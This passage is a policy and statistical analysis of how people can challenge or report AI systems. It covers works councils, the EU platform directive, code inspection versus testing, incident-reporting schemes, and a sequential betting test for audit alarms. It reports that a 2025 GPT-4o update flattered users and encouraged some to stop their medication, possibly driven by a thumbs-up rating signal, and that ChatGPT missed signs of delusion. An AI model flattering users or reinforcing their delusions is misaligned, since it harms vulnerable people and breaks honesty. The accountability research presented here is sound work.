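The courier can't order an inspection herself, but the directive gives a limited form of that power to representatives of platform workers. The platform must inform and consult them before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. If they need help examining the plans and forming an opinion, they can choose an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate. National law can limit how often representatives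 ask for one.

That threshold could cause disputes, because "workers" here means people with an employment relationship. A platform with thousands of couriers may say that nearly all of them are self-employed. The directive makes it easier for couriers to prove otherwise by presuming employment when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. Even so, representatives may have to win a dispute about employment status before anyone pays for their expert.

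The expert also has no explicit right to see the source code or run tests. The platform must disclose which kinds of decisions its systems make or support, the main parameters, and how much each one counts. These disclosures may be enough to discover that refusing orders lowers a courier's ranking, but not to find an error in how the software counts refusals.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government misses that deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and she may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither will get her account reopened quickly.

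### Works councils that can stop a rollout

Employees elect a works council to represent them within a company. In France, employers must consult the council before introducing new technology. The council can appoint an expert, and the employer normally pays 80% of the cost and the council 20%. The council usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert.

In February 2025, a court in Nanterre enforced this duty against an employer that had begun introducing several AI tools while the consultation was still open. The employer called this a pilot phase, but the court found that staff were already using the tools, at least in part, and treated the pilot as the start of the rollout. It ordered the employer to suspend the tools until the consultation was complete. Works councils brought similar disputes to courts in Créteil and Paris later that year.

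The council obtained this suspension without having to prove that the software was biased or inaccurate, but the suspension is temporary. The council's opinion doesn't bind the employer, and if the council gives no opinion by the deadline, the law treats it as having given a negative one. The employer can then go ahead. A council that wants changes therefore has to use the delay to persuade or embarrass the employer, and an expert's report could help with both.

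In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the council can ask a labour court to stop the employer from using the system in the meantime. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an expert whenever it has to assess AI as part of its duties. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on who the expert is and what the work will cost.

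This power has limits too. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court found no monitoring that required the council's consent, because the employees used their own accounts through a web browser and the employer couldn't see what they did there.

### How the two kinds of inspection differ

| | Criminal defendant in New Jersey | Platform workers under the directive | French works council | German works council |
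|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | The defendant | Workers' representatives | The council | The council |
| On what ground? | A particular need to examine the software | A new or substantially changed system | New technology | Duties that require it to assess AI |
| By when? | Before the judge admits the evidence | During consultation | Normally within two months, with an expert | When it has to assess the system |
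| Who rules? | The trial judge | A national court, if there is a dispute | A court, if there is a dispute | A labour court or, on the terms of use, a conciliation board |
| Who pays for the expert? | The defence, often with public money | The platform, above 250 workers and within reason | The employer 80%, the council 20% | The employer |
| What can the expert see? | Source code, bug reports and test records | Information about the plan, with no explicit right to code | Information needed for an opinion | Information needed for the assessment |
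| Does use stop? | Only in that trial, until the judge rules | Not automatically | A court can suspend it until the consultation ends | A court can suspend monitoring software |
| What follows? | The judge admits or excludes the evidence | The platform considers an opinion | The employer considers an opinion | An agreement or, on monitoring, a binding decision |

Pickett's expert can examine far more of the software than a works council's expert can, but his inspection doesn't stop prosecutors in other cases from using TrueAllele. A works council can hold back a system for the whole workforce, even if its expert never sees the code. This difference arises partly because the council acts before the software has affected anyone and so doesn't need to find an error in a particular result.

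### Secrecy and cost

Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a leak permanently destroys a trade secret. But in patent and copyright cases, courts already let each side's experts read a rival company's code. A defence expert with no interest in competing software is a smaller risk. Works councils and their experts also owe a duty of confidentiality under French and German law. Given these arrangements, refusing all access is hard to justify, particularly if it means convicting someone on evidence that his lawyer can't examine.

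The severity of the conditions matters as much as the decision to grant access. Few independent engineers could accept a $1 million penalty for a careless mistake, and the prosecution also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance. A company that offers an inspection on terms like these can be fairly sure nobody will accept.

Secrecy also raises the cost of inspections. The order proposed in Pickett's case would have let the defence use the material only in that case, so another defendant facing the same program might have to pay another expert to repeat the work. FST's hidden function became public after the news organisation ProPublica obtained an order releasing the code. A court could reduce this repeated expense by letting experts share confirmed errors with other defendants while keeping the code confidential.

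Cost is a better objection to a full code review in every small dispute. If an engineer charged $200 an hour for 100 hours, the review would cost $20,000. That is reasonable in a murder trial or for a system that schedules 5,000 employees, at $4 each, but it would make no sense for one courier's disputed €30 bonus. The directive sensibly gives the courier a review of the decision and gives her representatives the expert. Where an inspection is worthwhile, it seems fair for the employer or platform to pay, since it chose the software and benefits from it.

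### Reading the code or running the software

A code review suits TrueAllele because people wrote its statistical method into the program. A language model's code, by contrast, mostly describes how to calculate with billions of numbers that were set in training. An engineer could read every line without learning why the AI Arbitrator left out the subcontractor's email or whether it favours contractors, and reading the numbers would hardly help.

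An affected party would usually learn more about such a model by running pairs of tests that differ in one irrelevant detail than by reading the code. Testing also exposes less of the company's property, because the model can stay on the company's computers.

Even for DNA software, test access can do more than the New Jersey judges suggested. It is true that no one can look up the correct ratio for a swab. But an expert can compare the swab with the profiles of many randomly chosen strangers who had no contact with the gun. If the program's probabilities are correct, the average ratio across all possible strangers is 1. It follows that

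P(LR ≥ k | a stranger) ≤ 1/k

because a larger share of ratios of k or more would push the average above 1. Among 100,000 strangers, no more than about 100 should therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If 900 do, the program exaggerates, and the defence can show this without reading any code. The test can't directly confirm a ratio in the billions, since that would take billions of strangers.

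It could also miss a fault like FST's. A program that ignored certain loci in a swab, whatever the suspect's profile, could pass because its ratios would still be correct for the data it used. But the defendant would lose the one locus that suggested the DNA was not his.

The same applies to software built around a language model. Ordinary code decides which documents reach the model, how much of a long file to cut, and what score triggers a refusal. If that code dropped Exhibit 14 before the model saw it, thousands of test runs on the shortened file would not reveal the omission. An expert would find it by checking the code or the log of what the model received. A sensible order would therefore cover test access, the logs and the surrounding code, and could often leave out the model's billions of numbers, which its developer most wants to protect.

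## Proposals for letting users report AI incidents

A courier disputing a €30 bonus can't pay an engineer to examine the platform's software, but she can report what happened. An *incident report* is an account of a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, sent to its operator, a regulator or an independent body. Researchers have proposed several schemes for collecting such reports from the public, and the EU, China and California have laws that provide for some kind of reporting.

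Reporting an AI system is much weaker than challenging it. A party who challenges an arbitrator gets a ruling, even if she loses. Someone who reports a system alerts people who may be able to act, but usually nobody has to answer her, and the software continues processing her case. However, reports can connect cases that look unrelated. A screening company can dismiss one tenant's complaint about being matched to a stranger's conviction as a clerical error, but 200 such complaints from people with common surnames would strongly suggest that the company's matching rule is at fault.

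### Combining reports about one system

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a scheme that looks for such patterns. *Aggregated individual reporting* collects reports about one system from the people it affects and acts on what they have in common. It works in four steps:

1. An administrator chooses the system and decides who counts as affected by it.
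2. Those people report specific bad experiences whenever they have them.
3. The administrator combines the reports as they come in.
4. If the combined reports meet a condition set in advance, the administrator takes an action that was also set in advance.

Existing incident databases mostly list news events involving any AI system. Readers can count the entries by type of harm but can't learn how a particular lender's software behaves. According to Dai and colleagues, no public scheme of the kind they describe is in mainstream use for AI.

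What a reporting system can achieve depends partly on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed its AI and can fix it, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A business customer, such as a hospital that has bought software to write up doctors' appointments, can change how its staff use the product and press the supplier for repairs. An outsider, such as a charity or a government agency, knows little beyond what the reports contain and can't change the software, but it can go to the press or to court.

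How to combine reports depends on the harm. An administrator worried about discrimination can check whether one group of loan applicants reports unfair refusals unusually often. Software can cluster similar written complaints for a person to read. Clustering gives weaker evidence than a statistical test, but it can find problems nobody thought to test for.

Fixing the action in advance is the best part of the proposal, because a company that waits for the results before deciding what counts as serious can always decide that nothing does. But the reporter may still get very little. In the bank example, a non-profit discovers that the bank refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, and starts gathering evidence for a discrimination case. In the hospital example, the supplier gets feedback and the doctors get guidance on using the software. Neither action reopens the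 case of anyone who reported. (In the hospital, only healthcare workers report, although a patient may be the first to notice a wrong dose in her notes.)

An administrator could go further and promise that everyone with an open case will get a human review as soon as the reports meet the condition. That would come close to letting applicants challenge the AI while it is still deciding, and no applicant would have to prove the fault alone.

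### Complaints about banks and reports about vaccines

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a public database of complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies. The tenant could file a complaint there about her screening company. The bureau forwards the complaint to the company without settling it, and the company generally has to respond within 15 days.

VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, lets patients and doctors report health problems that follow a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. Two federal health agencies look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, rather than ruling on each report. In July 1999, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, one of the agencies recommended postponing the use of a new rotavirus vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine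 that October.

Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came out of the complaint database, which they attribute to its focus on resolving complaints one at a time. They probably understate the database's effect, since the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. Academics have also found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, so the same data can be used both to resolve individual complaints and to find wider problems. VAERS data can also show who is at risk. For example, researchers used it to link heart inflammation after Covid vaccines to younger men.

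The bank model is better for someone whose case is still open because they get an answer, even if it comes from the company they are complaining about. The vaccine model doesn't help that person directly, but it can halt a product for everyone before anyone has proved what went wrong. An AI scheme could do both by forwarding each complaint to the company with a deadline for replying, and then counting the complaints.

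### A flattering chatbot and a quick rollback

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained online that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Some showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week later.

None of these users had standing, but their complaints succeeded. The fault affected nearly everyone at once, the examples were funny or alarming enough to spread, and likes and reposts gave a rough count of the complaints. OpenAI could also go back to an earlier version. The institutions that dropped the Stanford vaccine algorithm and the A-level grading algorithm within days also had an easy alternative.

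A formal reporting channel would probably not have made the rollback much faster. But OpenAI could have learned more from the complaints, particularly if each report included the conversation and the model version. Staff could then have compared complaints from before and after the update, and separated users who found the chatbot irritating from those it had told to stop their medication. Someone should have contacted the second group. Setting a condition for rollback in advance would also have made the outcome depend less on public embarrassment.

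ChatGPT already had a feedback channel, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on those ratings, which may have made the flattery worse because people tend to like answers that agree with them. A useful report form therefore has to ask users what harm an answer did, not just whether they liked it.

OpenAI responded more slowly to a less visible harm. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed what *Rolling Stone* called "spiritual delusions" in long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not explain all of them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, so Dai and colleagues are too harsh when they write that the company has published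 no post explicitly addressing the problem. But the acknowledgement came about three months after the *Rolling Stone* article, whereas OpenAI had responded to the flattery in a week.

Dai and colleagues suggest that long personal stories on Reddit were less convincing evidence of a systematic fault than a wave of short posts on Twitter. They may be right, but they also point out that the delusions were harder to fix, which seems the more important reason. If the harm builds up over weeks of conversation, there may be no earlier version free of it.

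Victims of some harms are also unlikely to report them. A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed his destiny won't report it as a fault. His wife might, so a scheme that accepts reports only from account holders would miss the best witness. Such cases are rare enough that most users never see one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though the chatbot won't have caused these signs in all of them.

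There were earlier signs that someone could have followed up. Dai and other researchers found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a ChatGPT forum grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that an observer could have noticed this almost as it happened. This growth doesn't prove harm, but it would have been a good reason to start asking users about it.

### Proposals for a wider reporting system

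*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and they and other professionals could report others voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could also report. All reports would go to an independent body, under a common national standard that agencies could adapt to their own fields.

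The argument for combining the three kinds of reporting is that each has gaps. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The two AI databases that tried to capture every publicly known incident relied on the public to submit media reports, so a tenant whose case had no press coverage would have had little to submit.

Dixon and Frase propose that an independent agency investigate the root cause of significant incidents and recommend safety measures, much as air crash investigators do. The public could then report incidents to a body that doesn't sell the product. But the recommendations don't include a reply to the person who reports an incident or a ruling on their case.

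Congress has considered a more modest national hub. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes bills introduced in 2024 that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting within NIST, the US standards agency. None became law. Companies might speak more freely to NIST than to a regulator because NIST can't fine them. But NIST also couldn't order a company to stop using faulty software on someone's application.

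Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

1. Whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable.
2. Who sends reports and who receives them.
3. Whether reports concern safety, rights or security.
4. Whether they cover only actual harm, or also near misses and dangerous conditions.
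5. Whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
6. Who learns the reporter's identity.
7. What the recipient does next.

The first choice, whether the system is meant for learning or accountability, affects most of the others because the two aims call for opposite designs. For example, an airline mechanic is more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't lead to a fine. Few systems manage both aims, so Wei and Heim suggest running separate ones. A person who has lost a flat or a loan mainly wants accountability, and a system designed for learning will give her little of it, even if it works well. For the last choice, what to do after a report, they list sharing information, publishing it, auditing and regulatory action, but not replying to the person who reported.

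The proposals give good reasons to let the public report AI incidents. In a study of one emergency department, staff reports identified most of the new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped find others. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, since a mechanic and an air traffic controller notice different things.

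Another proposal deals with where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compares 12 existing channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. A flaw can affect several companies' models at once, but recipients rarely pass reports on, so a conscientious reporter has to fill in several forms.

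FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, has six required fields. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to send as evidence. They can then send one standard report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The form builds on a 2025 proposal by some of the same researchers, which also called for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

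FLARE-AI accepts reports about any system from anyone, but no recipient has to act on them. Dai and colleagues similarly criticise flaw disclosure in general for usually handling one report at a time, with no fixed response to a pattern of reports. The FLARE-AI form is also less useful to a tenant than to a security researcher. A tenant-screening company is probably not among its recipients, and Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations but no group that represents renters, patients or workers. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

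### What the law provides

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national authority. Software that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants generally counts as high-risk, and a serious incident can be a death, an injury or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, but 10 if someone has died and two for the most widespread breaches or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

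That is a strong follow-up, but the user can't trigger it herself. She can still write to the provider, and a dated letter could later help prove when the provider learned of the incident and when its 15 days began.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, whether or not they are affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle complainants to a decision or set a deadline. Unlike the GDPR, it also doesn't give them a right to go to court if the authority fails to respond within three months.

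Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a significant decision that relied on a high-risk system. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help the person contest the decision, but the right applies only after the decision has been made and doesn't include a review.

The AI omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the Act began to apply six days later, on 2 August. The omnibus kept that date for all three articles but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).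 Articles 73 and 86 cover only high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect until those rules apply.

Even then, they may not apply to older software. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using today's scoring software without ever having to give customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would often still require one.

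People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of rules that do apply, such as the ban on certain manipulative practices. If the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the EU's AI Office generally supervises it. The omnibus lets the Office use its powers after such a complaint, including ordering access to the system, without first opening a formal investigation. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a company, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, but it has no such deadline for complaints from the public.

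China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to set up a channel for complaints, publish how long they take to respond, and tell people the outcome. The provider still decides the complaint itself.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, lists four things that a reporting system has to specify: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. It doesn't list what the recipient must do with a report. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, followed a few months later and has applied since January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

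The law also defines these incidents narrowly. They include a catastrophe caused by a model, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot flattering its users wouldn't normally qualify, nor would an AI wrongly rejecting a tenant.

| | Who reports | Who receives the report | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
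| Aggregated individual reporting | People the system affects | The developer, a business customer or an outsider | An action fixed in advance, if the reports meet the condition |
| CSET hybrid | Companies must, anyone may | An independent body | An investigation, if the incident is significant |
| NIST bills | Volunteers | NIST | No order against a company |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Whoever the reporter selects | Nothing |
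| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider must | A national authority or the AI Office | An investigation by the provider, and measures within seven days |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | A national authority or the AI Office | The authority takes the complaint into account |
| China's 2023 rules | Users and the public | The company | The company tells the person the outcome |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must, the public may | The Office of Emergency Services | A review of developers' reports only |

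None of these schemes pauses the reporter's own case.

### False reports and missing ones

A single false report about a chatbot does little damage, whereas a party at ICSID can suspend a case by filing one hopeless challenge. The risk comes from organised campaigns. Online crowds already flood businesses with hostile reviews for political reasons, and if 15 reports were enough to suspend a product, a competitor could arrange them. An administrator can guard against this by checking a random sample of reports before acting, although that takes time.

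Missing reports are harder to deal with. Studies of complaints to city governments have found that some neighbourhoods report the same kinds of problem less often than others. If a faulty system harms 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 people in one group report it but only 2 in the other, the administrator could easily conclude that the second group has no problem. Some people can't report at all because they can't name the company that screened them, as was the case for nearly all the renters in TechEquity's survey.

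The remedy is to put the report form and the name of the system where people will find them, such as in the refusal letter. The administrator can also estimate how reporting rates differ and adjust for the differences, but a company will dispute the assumptions behind the estimates.

Automated complaints were a problem before chatbots could write them. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments that a US regulator received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. One college student submitted more than 7 million of them. Language models make this worse because they can give every complaint different wording and a plausible story. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

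It makes more sense to check whether the person reporting had a case before the AI system than to block every machine-written report. A tenant who writes poor English may use a chatbot to describe something that really happened. A lender can give each applicant a code that is valid for one report, which would stop one person from filing millions. This works less well for a general chatbot, where anyone can open several accounts. Codes also make anonymity harder to offer, but an outside body could hold the list of codes, so that the lender sees the complaint but not the name.

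### When the developer is the judge

Accurate reports achieve little if the recipient doesn't want to act on them. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

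Outsiders can sometimes collect data without the company's help. FairFare, a tool that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. But such projects often depend on grants and don't always last. UberCheats, an extension that let couriers check whether Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists.

A developer is still the natural place to collect reports, because users are already on its website and it can fix the fault fastest. But a law could require it to send a copy of every report to an outside body, which would do its own analysis and publish the totals. FLARE-AI's standard format would make this easy. The EU's AI Office would last longer in this role than a charity, since the omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources and lets the office recover its supervision costs from companies that break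 the rules.

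## A statistical test for when user reports should trigger an audit

A scheme meant to act once reports form a pattern needs a rule for recognising one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system affects. A fixed number of reports is a poor rule, because 50 complaints are far more worrying if the software has screened 1,000 tenants than if it has screened a million.

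If people with very common surnames make up 10% of a tenant-screening company's applicants but file 30% of the complaints, somebody should probably check how the software matches names. In the proposed test, the administrator chooses a factor β, and the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of the population. With β = 2, the surname group's share of complaints would have to exceed 20% by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Groups can also be defined by demographics or by which version of a program people used.

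### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

A group can file more than its share of reports because the system harms it more often, or because its members file more reports for the same amount of harm. Bayes' rule separates the two:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the average number. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then

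relative risk ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the system harms this group at least 40% more often than average.

This also gives a way to choose β. The administrator decides what relative risk would be unacceptable, estimates b and multiplies the two. The weak point is b, which can't be estimated from the reports alone. The administrator has to assume a value or measure it separately, for example by surveying a random sample of applicants. If b were 1.75, the alarm in this example would be compatible with no extra harm.

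### Why an ordinary test would raise too many alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the analyst checks the data once. But the administrator of a reporting scheme wants to check after every report, to act early. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk to about 19%, and someone who never stops checking will eventually get an alarm even if nothing is wrong.

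Watching many groups raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing a model for bias on many features does. With 29 independent groups and a 10% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 10% risk by the number of groups, so each gets about 0.34%.

### The betting test step by step

The test that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from the group. Let x be 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the group's population share. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − βμ), where λ, from 0 to 1, sets the size of the bet.

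If the group's true share of reports is βμ or less, these bets are at best fair, so he can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits his chance of *ever* reaching $290 to 1 in 290. This is why the administrator can check after every report.

The test uses logarithms, so that it can add instead of multiply. The group's score starts at 0, and each report changes it by

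ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

The alarm goes off when the score reaches

ln(number of groups / α)

where α is the permitted risk of any false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the line is ln(290), or 5.67. Each group has at most a 1 in 290 chance of a false alarm, which adds up to at most 10% for all 29.

For the surname group, μ = 0.1 and β = 2, so βμ = 0.2. With λ fixed at 0.4, a report from the group adds ln(1.32), or 0.278, to the score, and any other report subtracts 0.083. If every report comes from the group, the alarm goes off after 21 reports. If half do, the score rises by an average of 0.097 per report and the alarm goes off after about 59.

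The real method adjusts λ after each report, which matters most in close cases. Suppose the group files 22% of the reports, just above the 20% limit. At λ = 0.4, the score drifts down and the alarm will probably never go off. At λ = 0.125, the score rises and the alarm goes off after about 4,600 reports. A larger λ works better when the excess is large. If the group files half the reports, raising λ from 0.4 to 1 cuts the wait from 59 reports to about 31.

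Correcting for many groups adds relatively few reports, because the alarm threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With λ at 0.4 and half the reports coming from the group, an alarm takes about 24 reports if the administrator watches one group, 59 with 29 groups and 73 with 115.

### Heart inflammation after Covid vaccines

Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccinations. They kept the reports in their original order and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They also ran two tests that count a group's reports and compare the total with a limit. One is strict, and the other is approximate because its guarantee against false alarms holds only for large numbers of reports.

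| Test, with β = 2 | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Strict count | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The boys came later partly because regulators didn't authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. The result for the men doesn't depend much on β, since the betting test still flagged them after 80 reports at β = 3. The order in which reports arrive affects the result somewhat. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged some group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, and the strict count did so in about 20.

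This is a good result, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. An administrator watching 1,000 possible side effects in 29 groups would need a threshold of 12.58 instead of 5.67, and therefore about twice as many reports. The population shares were also estimates. The vaccination data gave age and sex separately, so the researchers multiplied the two shares, which is accurate only if the ratio of men to women among vaccinated people was the same at every age.

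A more basic limitation is that young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they could file more than their share of reports about a harmless one. Existing vaccine monitoring handles this problem better because it usually compares reports with the historical rate of the illness. The alarm would have been a good reason to investigate in March 2021, but not enough evidence to blame the vaccine.

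### Simulated complaints about mortgage refusals

The second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three large American lenders had turned down. Journalists at *The Markup* had already found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals. Dai and colleagues defined harm as being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

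Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways. In the first, financially healthy applicants were the most likely to report a refusal (90% did, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position). In the second, everyone reported. In the third, healthy applicants were the least likely to report, so most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm in question.

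The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

| β | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone reports | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
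| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In every column, the flagged groups suffered the harm much more often than average. When complaints were less relevant, alarms came earlier and the flagged groups were slightly less harmed. The approximate count needed only 60 to 85 reports at β = 1.2, compared with 1,065 to 2,002 for the strict count, but the groups flagged by the approximate count had somewhat lower relative risks.

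Increasing β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test take 11 to 26 times as long to raise an alarm. An administrator who requires very strong over-representation may therefore wait years for one. Starting with a low β and testing the same reports again at higher values is statistically valid, so the administrator doesn't have to choose the right β at the outset.

The test also did better here than its guarantee. In the third simulation, one group's relative reporting was 2.7, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The flagged groups' actual average was 1.76. But the researchers could check this only because they had the lending records. An outside charity with only complaints would not know whether the actual risk was higher than the guarantee. Even a high relative risk wouldn't prove discrimination, since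 the public mortgage data leave out credit scores.

### When the assumptions fail

The administrator has to know each group's population share. A lender can count its applicants, but an outsider may have to estimate the shares. If a group is estimated at 10% of applicants but is really 12%, its share of reports passes the β = 1.75 limit at only 1.46 times its true share of applicants. With b = 1.25, the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.17.

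Differences in reporting can cause more serious errors. If two groups of equal size suffer equal harm, but one files 20 reports and the other files 2, the first group accounts for 91% of the reports, which is 1.82 times its share of the population. If these proportions persist, the test at β = 1.75 will eventually flag the first group but never the second.

The people who stay silent are often those with the fewest resources. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm appears in a public database only if someone notices it, recognises it as an AI failure, keeps a record and gets that record to someone who reports it. In one of its examples, a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

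The basic version of the test also assumes that reports are independent, but they often aren't. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on software that writes up doctors' appointments. Of 470 doctors, 55 wrote all 467 comments, and one of them wrote 151. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine apparently came from a single specialist. The software may handle sleep medicine badly, or that doctor may complain more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a similar problem in a public database of AI incidents, where one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports about an incident.

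Counting each person only once would help with this, but not with publicity. A news story about mistaken identity would prompt more people with common surnames to report, and publishing running totals could have the same effect.

Organised campaigns are the most serious threat. In the worked example, 21 fake tenants could set off an alarm. The company could also prevent an alarm by filing fake complaints in the name of other groups, since four of those more than cancel one genuine report from the surname group. The statistical guarantee only covers chance, so the scheme still needs a safeguard against fraud, such as giving each applicant a code that works for one report.

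### Why small groups wait longer

If a system harms two groups to the same extent, the test tends to flag the larger one first. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the population and another 1%, and each group's share of the reports is three times its share of the population. With 29 groups, β = 2 and the best fixed λ for each, the test needs about 200 reports from all groups combined to flag the larger group and about 2,560 to flag the smaller one.

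The test needs a similar number of reports from each group. About 60 of the 200 reports come from the larger group, and about 77 of the 2,560 come from the smaller group, which takes far longer to supply them. In the mortgage trial, the researchers left out groups that made up less than 0.1% of applicants.

An administrator can give a small group a larger share of the permitted risk. If the 1% group gets half of the 10%, its line drops from 5.67 to 3.00 and its wait falls to about 1,350 reports. That is still much longer than the larger group's wait, and every other group now waits slightly longer. A small group with a serious complaint may do better to ask for an inspection directly, if the law gives it that right.

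### Extensions since 2025

Comparing groups can't detect a fault that affects everyone equally, because every group's share of the reports stays the same. For instance, the test would not have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o. For faults like that, an administrator can compare current reports with past ones.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this with 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum. Their method, PuLSE, sorts posts into topics and uses a similar test to detect when a topic has become over 5% more common. On 29 October 2024, almost six months before the flattering update, it would have raised an alarm about people using ChatGPT for therapy.

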